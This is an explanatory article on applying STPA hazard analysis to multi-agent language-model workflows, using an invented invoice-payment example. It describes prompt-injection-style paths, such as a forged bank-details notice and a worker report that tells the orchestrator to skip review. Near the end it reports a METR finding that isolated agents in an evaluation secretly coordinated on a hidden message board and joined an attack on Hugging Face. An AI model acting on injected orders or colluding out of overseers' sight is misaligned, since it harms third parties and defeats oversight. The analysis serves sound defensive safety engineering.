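# Hazard analysis of multi-agent language-model workflows

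## The workflows, the method and the example used throughout

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system can cause harm before it does. Engineers have mostly applied it to machines and plants, such as aircraft and chemical reactors, and multi-agent language-model workflows are a newer subject. In these workflows, several AI agents split a job and pass tasks and results to one another, while one or more people oversee the whole. Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting the next word. Organisations are starting to use such workflows for customer service, software development and office tasks such as paying invoices. A workflow can pay the wrong person or email private data to a stranger even when every agent in it works as its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding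 such cases in advance.

### Agents and how designers arrange them

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act and receive the results. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the loop. The model plans and decides whether to call a tool, such as a calendar or an email function. If it calls one, the result is added to the model's input for the next turn. So the model picks the next step while the job is running, whereas ordinary automation follows a plan that a programmer fixed beforehand.

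That flexibility reduces reliability, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia. A small change in the wording of a request can change what an agent does. Even an identical request can lead to a different action, because the model samples its output at random.

Agents are commonly arranged in one of three ways. In the first, an agent called the orchestrator splits a job into tasks, gives them to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. In the second, a pipeline, work runs one way, and each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input. In the third, peer agents exchange messages, and none has standing authority over another. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might agree on a delivery date. In all three, work moves by handoffs,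 in which one agent or person passes a task, a result or an authority to another.

Developers usually build multi-agent workflows with a framework such as LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework or Haystack, which lets them combine agents, tools, shared data and branching logic. A workflow can be flawed even when the framework's own code is sound. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents APSIS, a program that models a workflow as a graph of steps and their dependencies, then searches the graph for logical flaws before the workflow is deployed. It found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows.

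The Gradient Institute's guide has a finer classification, with four settings. The settings differ in who can talk to whom and how often, how goals are divided among the agents, how specialised the agents are and how long they keep their memory.

The single-agent equivalent is one agent that carries out a whole task, like a travel assistant that plans and books a trip. Reid and colleagues include it because every multi-agent system inherits the failures of single agents. In the centralised orchestrator setting, a central agent exchanges messages with specialised workers. The workers generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it poorly, everything downstream is affected. In a collaborative swarm, agents share one goal and communicate often and in all directions, with no central agent, and they can end up reinforcing one another's mistakes. In a distributed autonomous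 task force, each agent has its own lasting job. For example, a company's personnel, finance and IT departments might each run an agent, with the three coordinating only where their work meets. Each agent pursues its own department's aims, even though nobody has told it to compete, and the combined result can be worse for the company.

The four settings do not include a fixed pipeline. Reid and colleagues class it as a predefined chain of model calls, outside their definition of an agent system, though they add that errors cascade through pipelines too. A larger restriction is that they assume a single organisation configures and deploys every agent. Even under that favourable assumption, they warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Many business workflows will have to deal with an agent that belongs to another firm, which their settings do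 not cover.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components and study them separately. In failure modes and effects analysis, for instance, analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow. In their handbook for STPA users, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list the conditions for this to work. The components must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops among them. Analysts must also be able to study the interactions one pair of components at a time. A group of agents meets few of these conditions. One agent's output is another's input, and a worker's result changes the task that the orchestrator assigns next.

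In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson based a different account of accidents on systems theory, which studies properties that arise only when parts interact. The account, now called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when control is inadequate and the system crosses a limit. A broken part can cause this, so STAMP keeps every cause that the older methods look for. It adds flawed requirements, confused operators, poor management and unsafe interactions between working parts. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that these unsafe interactions are growing in number and importance as causes of accidents.

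Leveson's standard example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft was designed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced brief false signals, as was normal for them. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and cut the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The spacecraft was lost even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

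The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, happened in a similar way. An automatic device closed a line to keep liquid out of the gas flare, as designed. This also trapped the gas, pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor blew up.

A milder case from the handbook more closely resembles a workflow that involves more than one company. A car rental firm in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices and disabled the cars. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

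*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines failure against a component's own requirements, so by that definition the lander's software did not fail, because it met its specification. One could still call it a failure, since the specification was wrong. Whichever definition is used, component tests cannot detect the error, because they compare behaviour with the specification. Making the software more reliable would only make it follow the faulty specification more consistently.

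Leveson describes software that causes losses while doing exactly what its developers intended. Language-model agents do that, but they also make mistakes that nobody intended, which makes them more like human staff than like a brake controller. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) develops this comparison. Industries that depend on people assume that human error is unavoidable and manage it by redesigning the surroundings, using measures such as clearer interfaces, defined roles, and limits on the damage a mistake can do. The paper proposes the same for agents and matches causes of human error to counterparts in software. For example, "lack of communication" becomes an agent that does not receive adequate information about the system or returns incomplete output. The paper is an agenda, published in a conference track for early ideas, and offers no experiment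 to show that these methods work for agents. The reasoning holds up well enough without one, because nobody knows how to make an agent free of error.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA applies the accident model, starting with a statement of what must not happen. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions it may meet. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the two because designers can control only hazards. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. Each hazard names the system, the condition and the losses it can lead to. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which is a condition the system must meet to avoid the hazard. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy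 minimum separation". The handbook recommends listing no more than seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. "Brake failure", for example, is a cause, and listing it as a hazard narrows the search too early. For agents, Doshi and colleagues suggest finding the losses by listing everyone the system affects, asking what each of them values, and inverting the answers.

In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom, by which actions, and what feedback comes back. It consists of control loops. In the handbook's example, an airliner's automatic brake, the controller is the brake unit and the process it controls is the wheel brakes. Its control action, the command it sends them, is "brake". Sensors give it feedback on wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. The unit uses this feedback to form a process model, which is a controller's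 representation of the process it controls and of the other controllers. Here the model represents whether the aircraft has landed and whether it is still moving. The control algorithm is the rule that determines which commands the unit gives, based on the process model.

"Believes" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind. In conventional software, the process model is a set of stored values. In an agent, it is the text in the agent's input and whatever its memory holds. A controller can follow its rule correctly and still cause harm if its process model is wrong. For example, when an aircraft skids, its wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. The brake controller then registers a standstill and stops braking while the aircraft is still rolling.

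In the third step, the analyst examines each control action to find when it would be unsafe. A control action is unsafe if, in some context, it leads to a hazard when it is given, withheld, mistimed, or held for too long or too short a time. Context matters because braking, for example, is necessary on landing but dangerous on take-off. Leveson and Thomas hold that these four types of unsafe control action cover every possibility.

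| Type of unsafe control action | The brake unit |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does not brake while the aircraft rolls out after landing |
| Given when it should not be | Brakes during a normal take-off |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Brakes too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which describe the causes that could produce an unsafe control action or stop a safe one from taking effect. Suppose the brakes do not engage on landing. The analyst may find that the unit received no touchdown signal because the wheels slid on the wet runway without turning. Or the unit may have sent the right command, but a wiring fault kept it from reaching the brakes. Each scenario can lead to a requirement, a design change or a test.

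Researchers have begun to apply these steps to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs hazard analysis, and represents the model, its validators and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards it lists include a model call that is never logged and a report that is emailed while validation errors are still open. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply the method to coding agents inside a generic AI company and call the result a proof of concept. They concede that other analysts working from the same material would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They say the method provides a record of the analysts' judgements that a second person can audit.

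It is unsettled how much better STPA is than other methods. The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and more. Leveson, who developed STPA and has an interest in the answer, wrote in 2026 that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the most common method in the process industry, and that the published ones have weaknesses. The main reason to use STPA on agents is that it examines interactions, and a multi-agent workflow adds interactions between agents.

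### The invoice-payment workflow

The running example is invented. A company buys goods from many suppliers and has a group of agents pay the invoices, with one person in the loop.

| Part | Run by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The company | Receives messages and invoices, gives tasks to the three workers, puts together payment proposals |
| Records worker | The company | Keeps the suppliers' bank details |
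| Matching worker | The company | Compares each invoice with the purchase order |
| Payment worker | The company | Checks the account on a proposal and releases the payment |
| Reviewer agent | The company | Reads each payment proposal and passes it or returns it to the orchestrator |
| Finance officer (a person) | The company | Approves proposals of €10,000 or more before release |
| Supplier's agent | The supplier | Sends invoices, reminders and changes of details |

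In the Gradient Institute's terms, this is a central orchestrator with specialised workers, plus an outsider, the supplier's agent. As a peer, it can make requests of the company's agents but has no authority over them. The company can't configure it or see its instructions.

The company will not accept two losses: money lost (L1) and supplier data disclosed (L2). Four hazards lead to them.

- H1: payment to an unverified account [L1]
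- H2: an invoice paid twice [L1]
- H3: a due invoice left unpaid [L1]
- H4: supplier data sent to someone not entitled to it [L2]

An account is verified once the company has confirmed it with the supplier through a channel other than the message that supplied the details, for instance by calling a phone number already on file. Paying an unverified account is a hazard because in the worst case the account belongs to a thief, even though most changes of bank details are genuine. Paying twice is a hazard because the supplier may go bankrupt before refunding the extra payment, even if it is honest. H3 costs the company money in interest and late fees.

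H4 can occur without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent whose user has a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain the change, telling them what the appointment is for.

### One payment to the wrong account

A packaging supplier sends an invoice for €8,400. Two days earlier, a fraudster posing as a colleague had written to the supplier's accounts mailbox to say that the firm had changed banks and customers should pay into a new account. The supplier's agent has instructions to forward such notices to customers, and it forwards this one.

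The company's orchestrator passes the change of supplier details to the records worker, as instructed. The records worker's instructions say it must keep bank details in line with the latest notice from each supplier, so it replaces the old account number with the new one. Its designers left out any check of the account because the payment worker is responsible for that.

When the invoice arrives, the matching worker compares it with the purchase order. The goods, quantity and price agree, so it reports a match. The orchestrator draws up a payment proposal with the account number from the records. The reviewer agent reads the proposal, finds a matched invoice from a known supplier at the expected price, and passes it. The proposal is for €8,400, which is too small to go to the finance officer. The payment worker then checks the account, which its instructions define as comparing the account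 number on the proposal with the one in the records. The numbers are identical because the first was copied from the second, so the payment worker releases the money to the fraudster.

That is H1, followed by L1. A person sent the false notice, but every one of the company's agents handled it as instructed. The gap was between two sets of instructions. One left the account check to the payment worker, and the other made the records the standard to check against. As a result, an account counted as checked when two copies agreed, much as a signal from the lander's legs was taken to mean that it had reached the ground.

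Suppose the company had tested its agents one at a time. The tester gives the records worker a notice of new bank details and checks whether it stores them accurately. The payment worker gets one proposal with the right account and one with a wrong digit, and should pay the first and stop the second. All the agents would pass, and the workflow would still be flawed even if none of them ever made a mistake. Testing the whole workflow with a forged notice would expose the flaw, but somebody would have to think of that test, and nothing in any single agent's specification suggests it.

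Storing the new account does no harm if the company calls the supplier before it pays, and neither does releasing the payment if the records hold only verified accounts. Together, the two actions form an unsafe combination, which is a set of control actions by two or more controllers that is hazardous when taken together. A test with only one agent cannot include both actions.

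## Drawing who controls whom in an agent workflow

In the second step of STPA, the analyst draws a control structure, which shows which controllers can affect the same payment and what information each of them has. The analyst needs both to find an unsafe combination. Controllers sit above whatever they direct, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The diagram shows functions rather than equipment, so a command that passes through three servers is still one arrow. Leveson and Thomas add that an arrow means only that the sender can send the command or information. The sender may fail to send it, and the receiver may ignore it.

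Leveson and Thomas derive the diagram from responsibilities. They divide the safety constraints among the controllers and identify the control actions each one needs to do its part. Then they ask what each controller must know to choose the right action, and which feedback would supply that knowledge. This order suits a workflow that has not been built. When the agents are already running, it is quicker to list what exists, draw it, and then use the responsibilities to find what is missing.

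### Listing the parts

The list covers every agent, person, tool and shared store. *Design and Implementation of Agentic Orchestrations and Orchestration of Agents* (2026) gives a formal definition that can serve as a checklist, with separate sets for language-model agents, people, other services and written process descriptions. It also includes a number for how much of the process the designers have spelled out. At zero, the order of work depends on the model, so nobody knows it beforehand.

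The orchestrator could get a €12,000 proposal paid without the finance officer's approval if the €10,000 approval limit is only a sentence in its instructions, but not if ordinary code enforces the limit. The arrow looks the same in both cases, so the analyst should write beside it whether code or a model enforces the limit.

For the invoice workflow, the list starts with the five company agents, the finance officer and the supplier's agent. The analyst adds three shared stores (the supplier records, the purchase orders and the payment history) and two tools (email and the connection to the bank). The staff who write the agents' instructions also belong on the list, because in the fraud no agent received both of the conflicting instructions and only the staff could have noticed the conflict. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine-learning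 parts, counts training, human oversight and government regulation among the possible controllers.

Some tools are also agents. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, a subagent is a type of tool. Another agent calls it like any other tool, but the subagent has its own language model and its own tools. For example, a document reader might explore a file system and pick out the relevant files. If the matching worker uses a similar reader for invoices, and that reader chooses which attachments to open, it is a controller and needs its own box, whereas a program that only copies the total from a fixed place on the page is a tool.

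### Marking the messages

Next, the analyst lists every type of message and marks each as a control action, feedback or coordination between equals. For Leveson and Thomas, a control action is a decision made to serve a goal, and it usually comes from someone who supervises the receiver. A message can trigger a response without being a control action. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but the declaration is feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control. The analyst draws messages between equals horizontally.

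| From | To | Message | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | All company agents | Instructions | Control |
| Orchestrator | Records worker | Update this supplier's details | Control |
| Records worker | Orchestrator | Details updated | Feedback |
| Orchestrator | Matching worker | Compare this invoice with the order | Control |
| Matching worker | Orchestrator | Match or mismatch, with comments | Feedback |
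| Orchestrator | Reviewer agent | Payment proposal | Feedback |
| Reviewer agent | Orchestrator | Pass or return | Control |
| Orchestrator | Finance officer | Proposal of €10,000 or more | Feedback |
| Finance officer | Orchestrator | Approve or refuse | Control |
| Orchestrator | Payment worker | Pay this proposal | Control |
| Payment worker | Bank connection | Release the payment | Control |
| Payment worker | Orchestrator | Paid or stopped | Feedback |
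| Supplier's agent | Orchestrator | Invoices and reminders | Coordination |
| Supplier's agent | Orchestrator | Change of details | Feedback and possible control |
| Orchestrator | Supplier's agent | Questions about an invoice | Coordination |

The reviewer agent goes above the orchestrator in the diagram, even though the orchestrator sends it work, because the reviewer can send a proposal back and the orchestrator cannot overrule that decision. A flowchart of the same workflow would put the reviewer one step after the orchestrator and would not show this authority.

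### What each controller must know

Each controller now needs a process model. Because agents depend on one another, an agent's model has to cover more than the process it controls. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, a study of teams of people and machines in aerospace, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) describe a generic controller that has models of the process it controls, its collaborators, other controllers and the environment.

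| Controller | What it must know | What it receives now |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Whether a notice comes from the supplier, and whether an invoice is new | The text of the message, the payment history |
| Records worker | Whether the company has confirmed a new account | Nothing |
| Matching worker | What the company ordered and at what price | The purchase orders |
| Payment worker | Whether the account is verified and the invoice still unpaid | The account number in the records, the payment history |
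| Reviewer agent | Whether the account is new, and what the workers did and did not check | The proposal |
| Finance officer | The same, and what the reviewer checked | The proposal and the reviewer's pass |

The gap in the payment worker's row is easier to miss than the obvious one in the records worker's row, because the payment worker receives feedback about the account. That feedback doesn't include whether anyone has confirmed the account.

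*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in new kinds of aircraft. When one agent has the authority to do something and another is responsible for the outcome, the responsible agent has to monitor the other, which adds to its work. In the invoice workflow, the records worker has the authority to change an account and the payment worker is responsible for paying the right one. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the records worker to the payment worker, which the current design lacks. The arrow needs to carry the source of each account number and the date somebody confirmed it.

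### When a report acts as an instruction

An aircraft's brake unit receives wheel speed as a number, and the unit's code determines how that number is used. A language model, by contrast, receives its instructions, its task, other agents' reports and the contents of documents as text in a single input. Developers can label the sources and train the model to give some of them priority, but the model still determines its next step from the text. Suppose the matching worker reports that the goods and price agree, and adds that the orchestrator should skip the review because the supplier has waited long enough. The message now contains an order as well as feedback, and the orchestrator may follow the order even though a worker has no authority to give it.

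The supplier's agent also has no authority over the company's agents, but it can write "our account has changed". By Leveson and Thomas's test, that message is feedback on the supplier records, not a control action, because it indicates that the account on file may be out of date. In the fraud, however, the message changed the account number in the records two handoffs later, just as an order from the staff would have.

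The analyst therefore draws the message twice:

- A solid arrow runs from the supplier's agent to the orchestrator. Its label is "supplier reports a new account", and its mark is feedback.
- A dashed arrow runs beside it, with the label "replace the account on file" and the mark possible control. It continues from the orchestrator to the records worker, because the orchestrator passes the notice on.

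In the third step of STPA, the analyst treats the dashed arrow like any other control action and asks when it would be hazardous. For example, it would lead to H1 if nobody at the company had confirmed the account.

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that a wrong mark seldom changes the results much. An analyst who marks a control action as feedback will not ask in the third step what happens if it is missing or late, but will ask in the fourth, which covers missing and late feedback. This is less reassuring for agents, because an order can arrive with sound feedback. The forged notice would turn up in the fourth step as false feedback, but the order to skip the review comes with the matching worker's report on the goods, which is accurate, complete and on time. The dashed arrow is there because an analyst who looks only for faulty feedback could easily miss that order.

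*Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes a hazard of this kind in its analysis of a language-model tool for hazard analysis. Someone tampers with the description of the system under study, and the altered text steers the tool's analysis.

A dashed arrow is worth drawing wherever text from someone without authority over an action can reach an agent that can take that action. Drawing one for every message would make the diagram unreadable. The analyst has to trace the text back to its origin, because agents quote and summarise one another. For example, a comment on an invoice can reach the payment worker through the matching worker's report and the payment proposal. A message limited to fixed values, such as "match" or "mismatch", needs no dashed arrow.

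### Seven dimensions of structure

Two arrows can look alike but stand for very different relationships. Kopeikin and colleagues classify relationships between controllers along seven dimensions. The analyst should classify each relationship separately, because a single classification of the whole workflow would be "mixed" on most dimensions. The table compares the relationships among the company's agents and the finance officer with those involving the supplier's agent.

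| Dimension | Options | Among the company's controllers | Company and supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Human–human, human–machine, machine–machine | Machine–machine, and human–machine for the finance officer | Machine–machine |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, mixed | Supervisory | Peer |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Local: workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator | Local: it reaches only the orchestrator |
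| Information exchange | Active messages, passive observation, none | Active, and passive through the shared stores | Active |
| Roles | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed | Ad hoc: the firms have agreed no procedure for changing an account |
| Origin | Co-designed, or meeting in the field | Co-designed | Meeting in the field |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Cooperative | Mixed motives |

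Several of these answers change the diagram. Connectivity is local, so the payment worker cannot ask the records worker where an account number came from. Passive observation means that one agent learns from what another has done, without a message between them. The payment worker does this when it reads an account number that the records worker stored, so the diagram needs arrows into and out of the supplier records.

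Agents' roles affect who has authority. In the invoice workflow, the orchestrator assigns every task, which *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) calls managerial orchestration. The paper also describes agents that assign themselves work, such as sections of a report that match their expertise. Self-assigned work has no "assign" arrow from above, so the analyst has to look for whoever controls the task list and the rules for taking tasks from it.

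The company cannot see the instructions of the supplier's agent, so the diagram shows that agent as a box with an unknown control algorithm, and the analysis has to allow for any message the agent can send.

Intent is the hardest of the seven to fill in. The supplier wants its money early and the company would rather pay on the due date, so "mixed motives" applies even though both firms are honest. In the fraud, the supplier's agent was not hostile, but it forwarded text from someone who was. Adding a separate box for anyone who can write to the supplier, with adversarial intent and a dashed arrow through the supplier's agent, helps. Without it, the analyst may class a sender as harmless and assume the same of everything it forwards.

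Kopeikin and colleagues tried the scheme on 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than systems already in use, though the sample was not representative. The scheme gives analysts useful questions, but they can't use it to determine which structures have more accidents. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, also adds nine collaborative dynamics, such as the transfer of authority, to the control structure to help analysts search for unsafe combinations.

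### Agents created during a run

Some orchestrators create subagents as they need them. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can act directly, delegate or finish. When it delegates, it creates a subagent by specifying an instruction, context, tools and a language model. An analyst can draw each type of subagent once and attach the rules for creating, directing and ending its instances. The analyst cannot draw the instances individually because they do not exist until the job is running.

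Suppose the invoice workflow gets busy at the end of the month, and the orchestrator creates an extra matching worker for each invoice. The rules might be as follows.

- Creating: only the orchestrator may create a matching worker, with a limit of fifty at a time. Each one can read the purchase orders and has no other access.
- Directing: a matching worker takes tasks only from the orchestrator and cannot create agents of its own.
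- Ending: a matching worker ends when it reports or after ten minutes, and its access ends with it. The orchestrator treats an unfinished comparison as a mismatch.

"Create", "assign" and "end" then become control actions, and each can be unsafe. For instance, if the orchestrator ends a matching worker too early, a genuine invoice may count as a mismatch and remain unpaid, which is H3.

A single box for the type can't show what happens between two instances. Kopeikin and colleagues solve this with indices. In their example of airborne collision avoidance, aircraft *i* and aircraft *j* each have their own flight crew and collision-avoidance system, and a separate type of arrow shows lateral coordination. An analyst can draw matching workers *i* and *j* in the same way and ask what they could do to each other's work. Both might receive the same invoice, one from the original email and the other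 from a reminder with the invoice attached. Each would correctly report a match, and the company could pay twice (H2).

This approach relies on the designers knowing the agent types in advance. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, treat agency as the authority to change parts of a control system while it operates. Their five-level scale runs from systems with fixed control laws to systems that can create new control architectures and objectives during operation. If an orchestrator can invent new kinds of agent, the analyst has no list of types to work from. The safest diagram then has a box for "any agent the orchestrator can create", with every tool and permission the orchestrator can pass on. This is pessimistic, but it is consistent with STPA, which is a worst-case method.

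### How much detail to draw

Leveson and Thomas begin with broad boxes and refine them later. They group two or three pilots into one flight crew, and replace a cockpit's buttons and levers with actions such as "climb". One reason is that each arrow adds work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions, four for each control action, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each unsafe control action.

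Agent workflows can have far more than 20 actions. *OptAgent* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for operating buildings that has 72 tool interfaces. At one control action per tool, the same ratios would give 288 unsafe control actions and 1,152 scenarios, not counting combinations. The tools fall into seven groups, including heating and ventilation, energy resources and simulation. Treating each group as one control action would give 28 unsafe control actions and 112 scenarios, which a small team can work through.

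A group should not mix tools that only read data with tools that change something, because the read-only tools make the whole group look harmless. The analyst should also split a box whenever its contents have different information or permissions. A single box called "workers" would have hidden the conflict behind the fraud.

Control actions sometimes need splitting as well. "Update this supplier's details" could cover both the bank account and the phone number. If a forged notice changes both, the company's verification call will go to the fraudster. The diagram should show the two updates as separate arrows, and the analyst should ask what happens when both changes arrive together.

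Some relationships do not fit into the diagram at any level of detail. Leveson and Thomas mention physical ones, such as parts close enough for a fire to spread between them. Similarly, several agents in a workflow may run on the same language model and tend to make the same mistakes. The analyst can write the model's name in each agent's box.

### Checking the diagram against the running workflow

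A diagram based on design documents and interviews shows what the designers intended. Four kinds of evidence show how the workflow really behaves.

Traces are the obvious place to start. The analyst takes a sample of runs, lists every pair of sender and receiver, and compares the list with the arrows in the diagram. If a pair has no arrow, the diagram is incomplete. An arrow without any traffic may represent something rare, such as a refusal by the finance officer, or something that exists only in the documents. Traces are limited to what the software logs.

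Agents can communicate through shared files without sending each other messages. For each file, the analyst finds out which agents can write to it and which can read it, and draws an arrow for each. The false account number reached the payment worker partly through the shared supplier records.

Memory carries text from one job to a later one. Suppose the orchestrator stores a note that a supplier's changes to its details have always been genuine. Months later, the note could influence how the orchestrator handles a forged change. The trace of the later run may show the note but not where it came from. Memory should therefore have its own box in the diagram, with an arrow from whatever writes to it and another to whatever reads it.

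Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what an agent can do regardless of its instructions. If all five company agents use the same login, the matching worker can change a bank account even though nobody told it to. The analyst draws an arrow for every hazardous action the credentials permit and marks the ones the design does not call for.

Even all four checks can miss a channel nobody thought to look for. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation communicated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy with assigned jobs, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A diagram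 based on the evaluation's design would have omitted both the message board and the hierarchy.

A missing arrow is therefore an assumption, and it needs more evidence when a safety constraint depends on it. If the constraint requires that two agents have no contact, the analyst should check network permissions and shared storage rather than rely on the design or on a few traces that show no contact. In the invoice workflow, this applies to the reviewer agent, which is supposed to judge a proposal without guidance from the orchestrator.

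### Common drawing errors

Drawing the diagram often exposes design flaws before the analyst examines any control actions. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it, and several controllers that can give one component conflicting commands. The table lists errors in the diagram itself, some from their checklist and some specific to agents.

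| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Boxes follow the order of work instead of authority | The diagram reads like a flowchart, and the reviewer has no arrow with which to return a proposal |
| Labels are vague, such as "result" or "command" | Nobody can say in what context the arrow would be unsafe |
| Labels name the medium, such as "email" | An invoice and a change of bank details share one arrow |
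| A responsibility has no matching control action | The payment worker must stop bad payments, but its only arrow is "release the payment" |
| An outsider is drawn as a subordinate | The company appears to command the supplier's agent, and the analysis assumes that it follows the company's rules |
| An agent is drawn as a tool | The box has no process model, yet the traces show it choosing its own tool calls |
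| A shared store is missing | An agent uses information that no arrow delivers to it |
| Text from outside has no source | A notice enters the workflow at the orchestrator, and no box represents its writer |
| One box stands for many instances | There is nowhere to show two matching workers with the same invoice |
| Arrows show only intended access | An agent's credentials permit actions that do not appear in the diagram |

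An analyst does not have to correct every error before moving on. Leveson and Thomas require only one controller, one control action and one controlled process to begin the third step, and they expect later steps to uncover missing feedback and controls. For the invoice workflow, the supplier records, the records worker and the payment worker would be enough to start, because those three parts contain the unsafe combination behind the fraud.

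## Finding combinations of actions that are unsafe together

The third step of STPA starts with single control actions. In an agent workflow, many of these delegate work. The invoice orchestrator assigns tasks, grants workers access to tools and data, accepts or rejects their results, and stops workers that have finished or become stuck, but it never changes a supplier's record or releases a payment itself. An aircraft's brake unit does not delegate in this sense, because wheel brakes, unlike workers, do not interpret instructions or report unfinished tasks as done.

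Kopeikin and colleagues write the parts of every unsafe control action in the same order: controller, type, action, context, hazard. The table gives one example of each type for the orchestrator.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The orchestrator does not stop a payment worker when it has started another one for the same invoice | H2 |
| Given when it should not be | The orchestrator accepts "details updated" as proof that an account is good when nobody has called the supplier | H1 |
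| Given too early, too late or out of order | The orchestrator assigns the comparison of an invoice with its order when the due date has already passed | H3 |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The orchestrator leaves a worker's access to one supplier's records open when the worker has moved on to writing to another supplier | H4 |

A worker keeps its access until somebody withdraws it, so a grant of access can last too long. Accepting a result happens at one moment, so the analyst need not ask how long it lasts.

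*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to several AI systems, reports that this step needed little modification. However, whether an action was early, late or too brief often depended on the people and organisations around the software, not only on technical timing. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, a drone operator approves a proposed course of action too late, when it no longer fits the mission's objectives. Similarly, if the supplier changed banks on Wednesday, the finance officer could approve Monday's proposal too late on Friday, even though the approval might be well within any time limit in the software.

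The most common unsafe control actions in *From Silos to Systems* involved a malfunctioning controller, such as an artificial pancreas whose pump did not release enough insulin. Others occurred without any technical failure, because processes did not fit together across teams. These are more like the fraud in the invoice workflow and are harder to find by looking at one controller at a time.

### What a list for each controller leaves out

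Suppose the analyst lists the unsafe control actions of the payment worker alone:

- It releases a payment when nobody has verified the account (H1).
- It releases a payment when the payment history shows that the company has already paid the invoice (H2).
- It does not release a payment when the invoice is due and the account is verified (H3).

Inverting these gives the worker three rules. It must not pay an unverified account, must not pay an invoice that the history shows as paid, and must pay a due invoice once the account is verified.

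The connection to the bank is slow, and the orchestrator gets no response for two minutes after assigning a payment. It treats the payment worker as crashed and starts another copy with the same proposal. This is a retry, a routine way for software to recover from a fault. But the first copy is still running. Each copy verifies the account, checks the payment history, finds the invoice unpaid and releases the payment. The company pays twice, even though both copies followed all three rules.

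A careful analyst could find this with ordinary STPA by including the other copy in the context, as in "the payment worker releases a payment when another copy is about to release the same one". But the analyst has to think of it, and has to do so again for every other pair of controllers. Kopeikin and colleagues make the same criticism, calling STPA powerful but saying that it needs more guidance to deal with collaboration systematically.

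### Nine ways in which controllers collaborate

Kopeikin supplies such guidance in STPA-Teaming, the extension of STPA from his 2024 MIT doctoral thesis. He designed it for aerospace systems in which people and machines share control as a human team does. It changes three of STPA's four steps. In the second step, the analyst adds nine collaborative dynamics to the control structure. In the third, the analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions as well as individual unsafe ones. In the fourth, the analyst looks for causes related to collaboration.

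The seven dimensions in the previous section describe how a group of controllers is arranged. The dynamics describe what the controllers do within that arrangement and how the arrangement can change. Some of the examples below go beyond the current invoice workflow.

| Dynamic | Plain meaning | An example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust to each other without one directing the other | The orchestrator and the supplier's agent settle a question about a delivery |
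| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of the loop that another needs | The payment worker pays using an account number from the records worker |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers' process models agree where they need to | The records worker and payment worker mean the same thing by a "checked" account |
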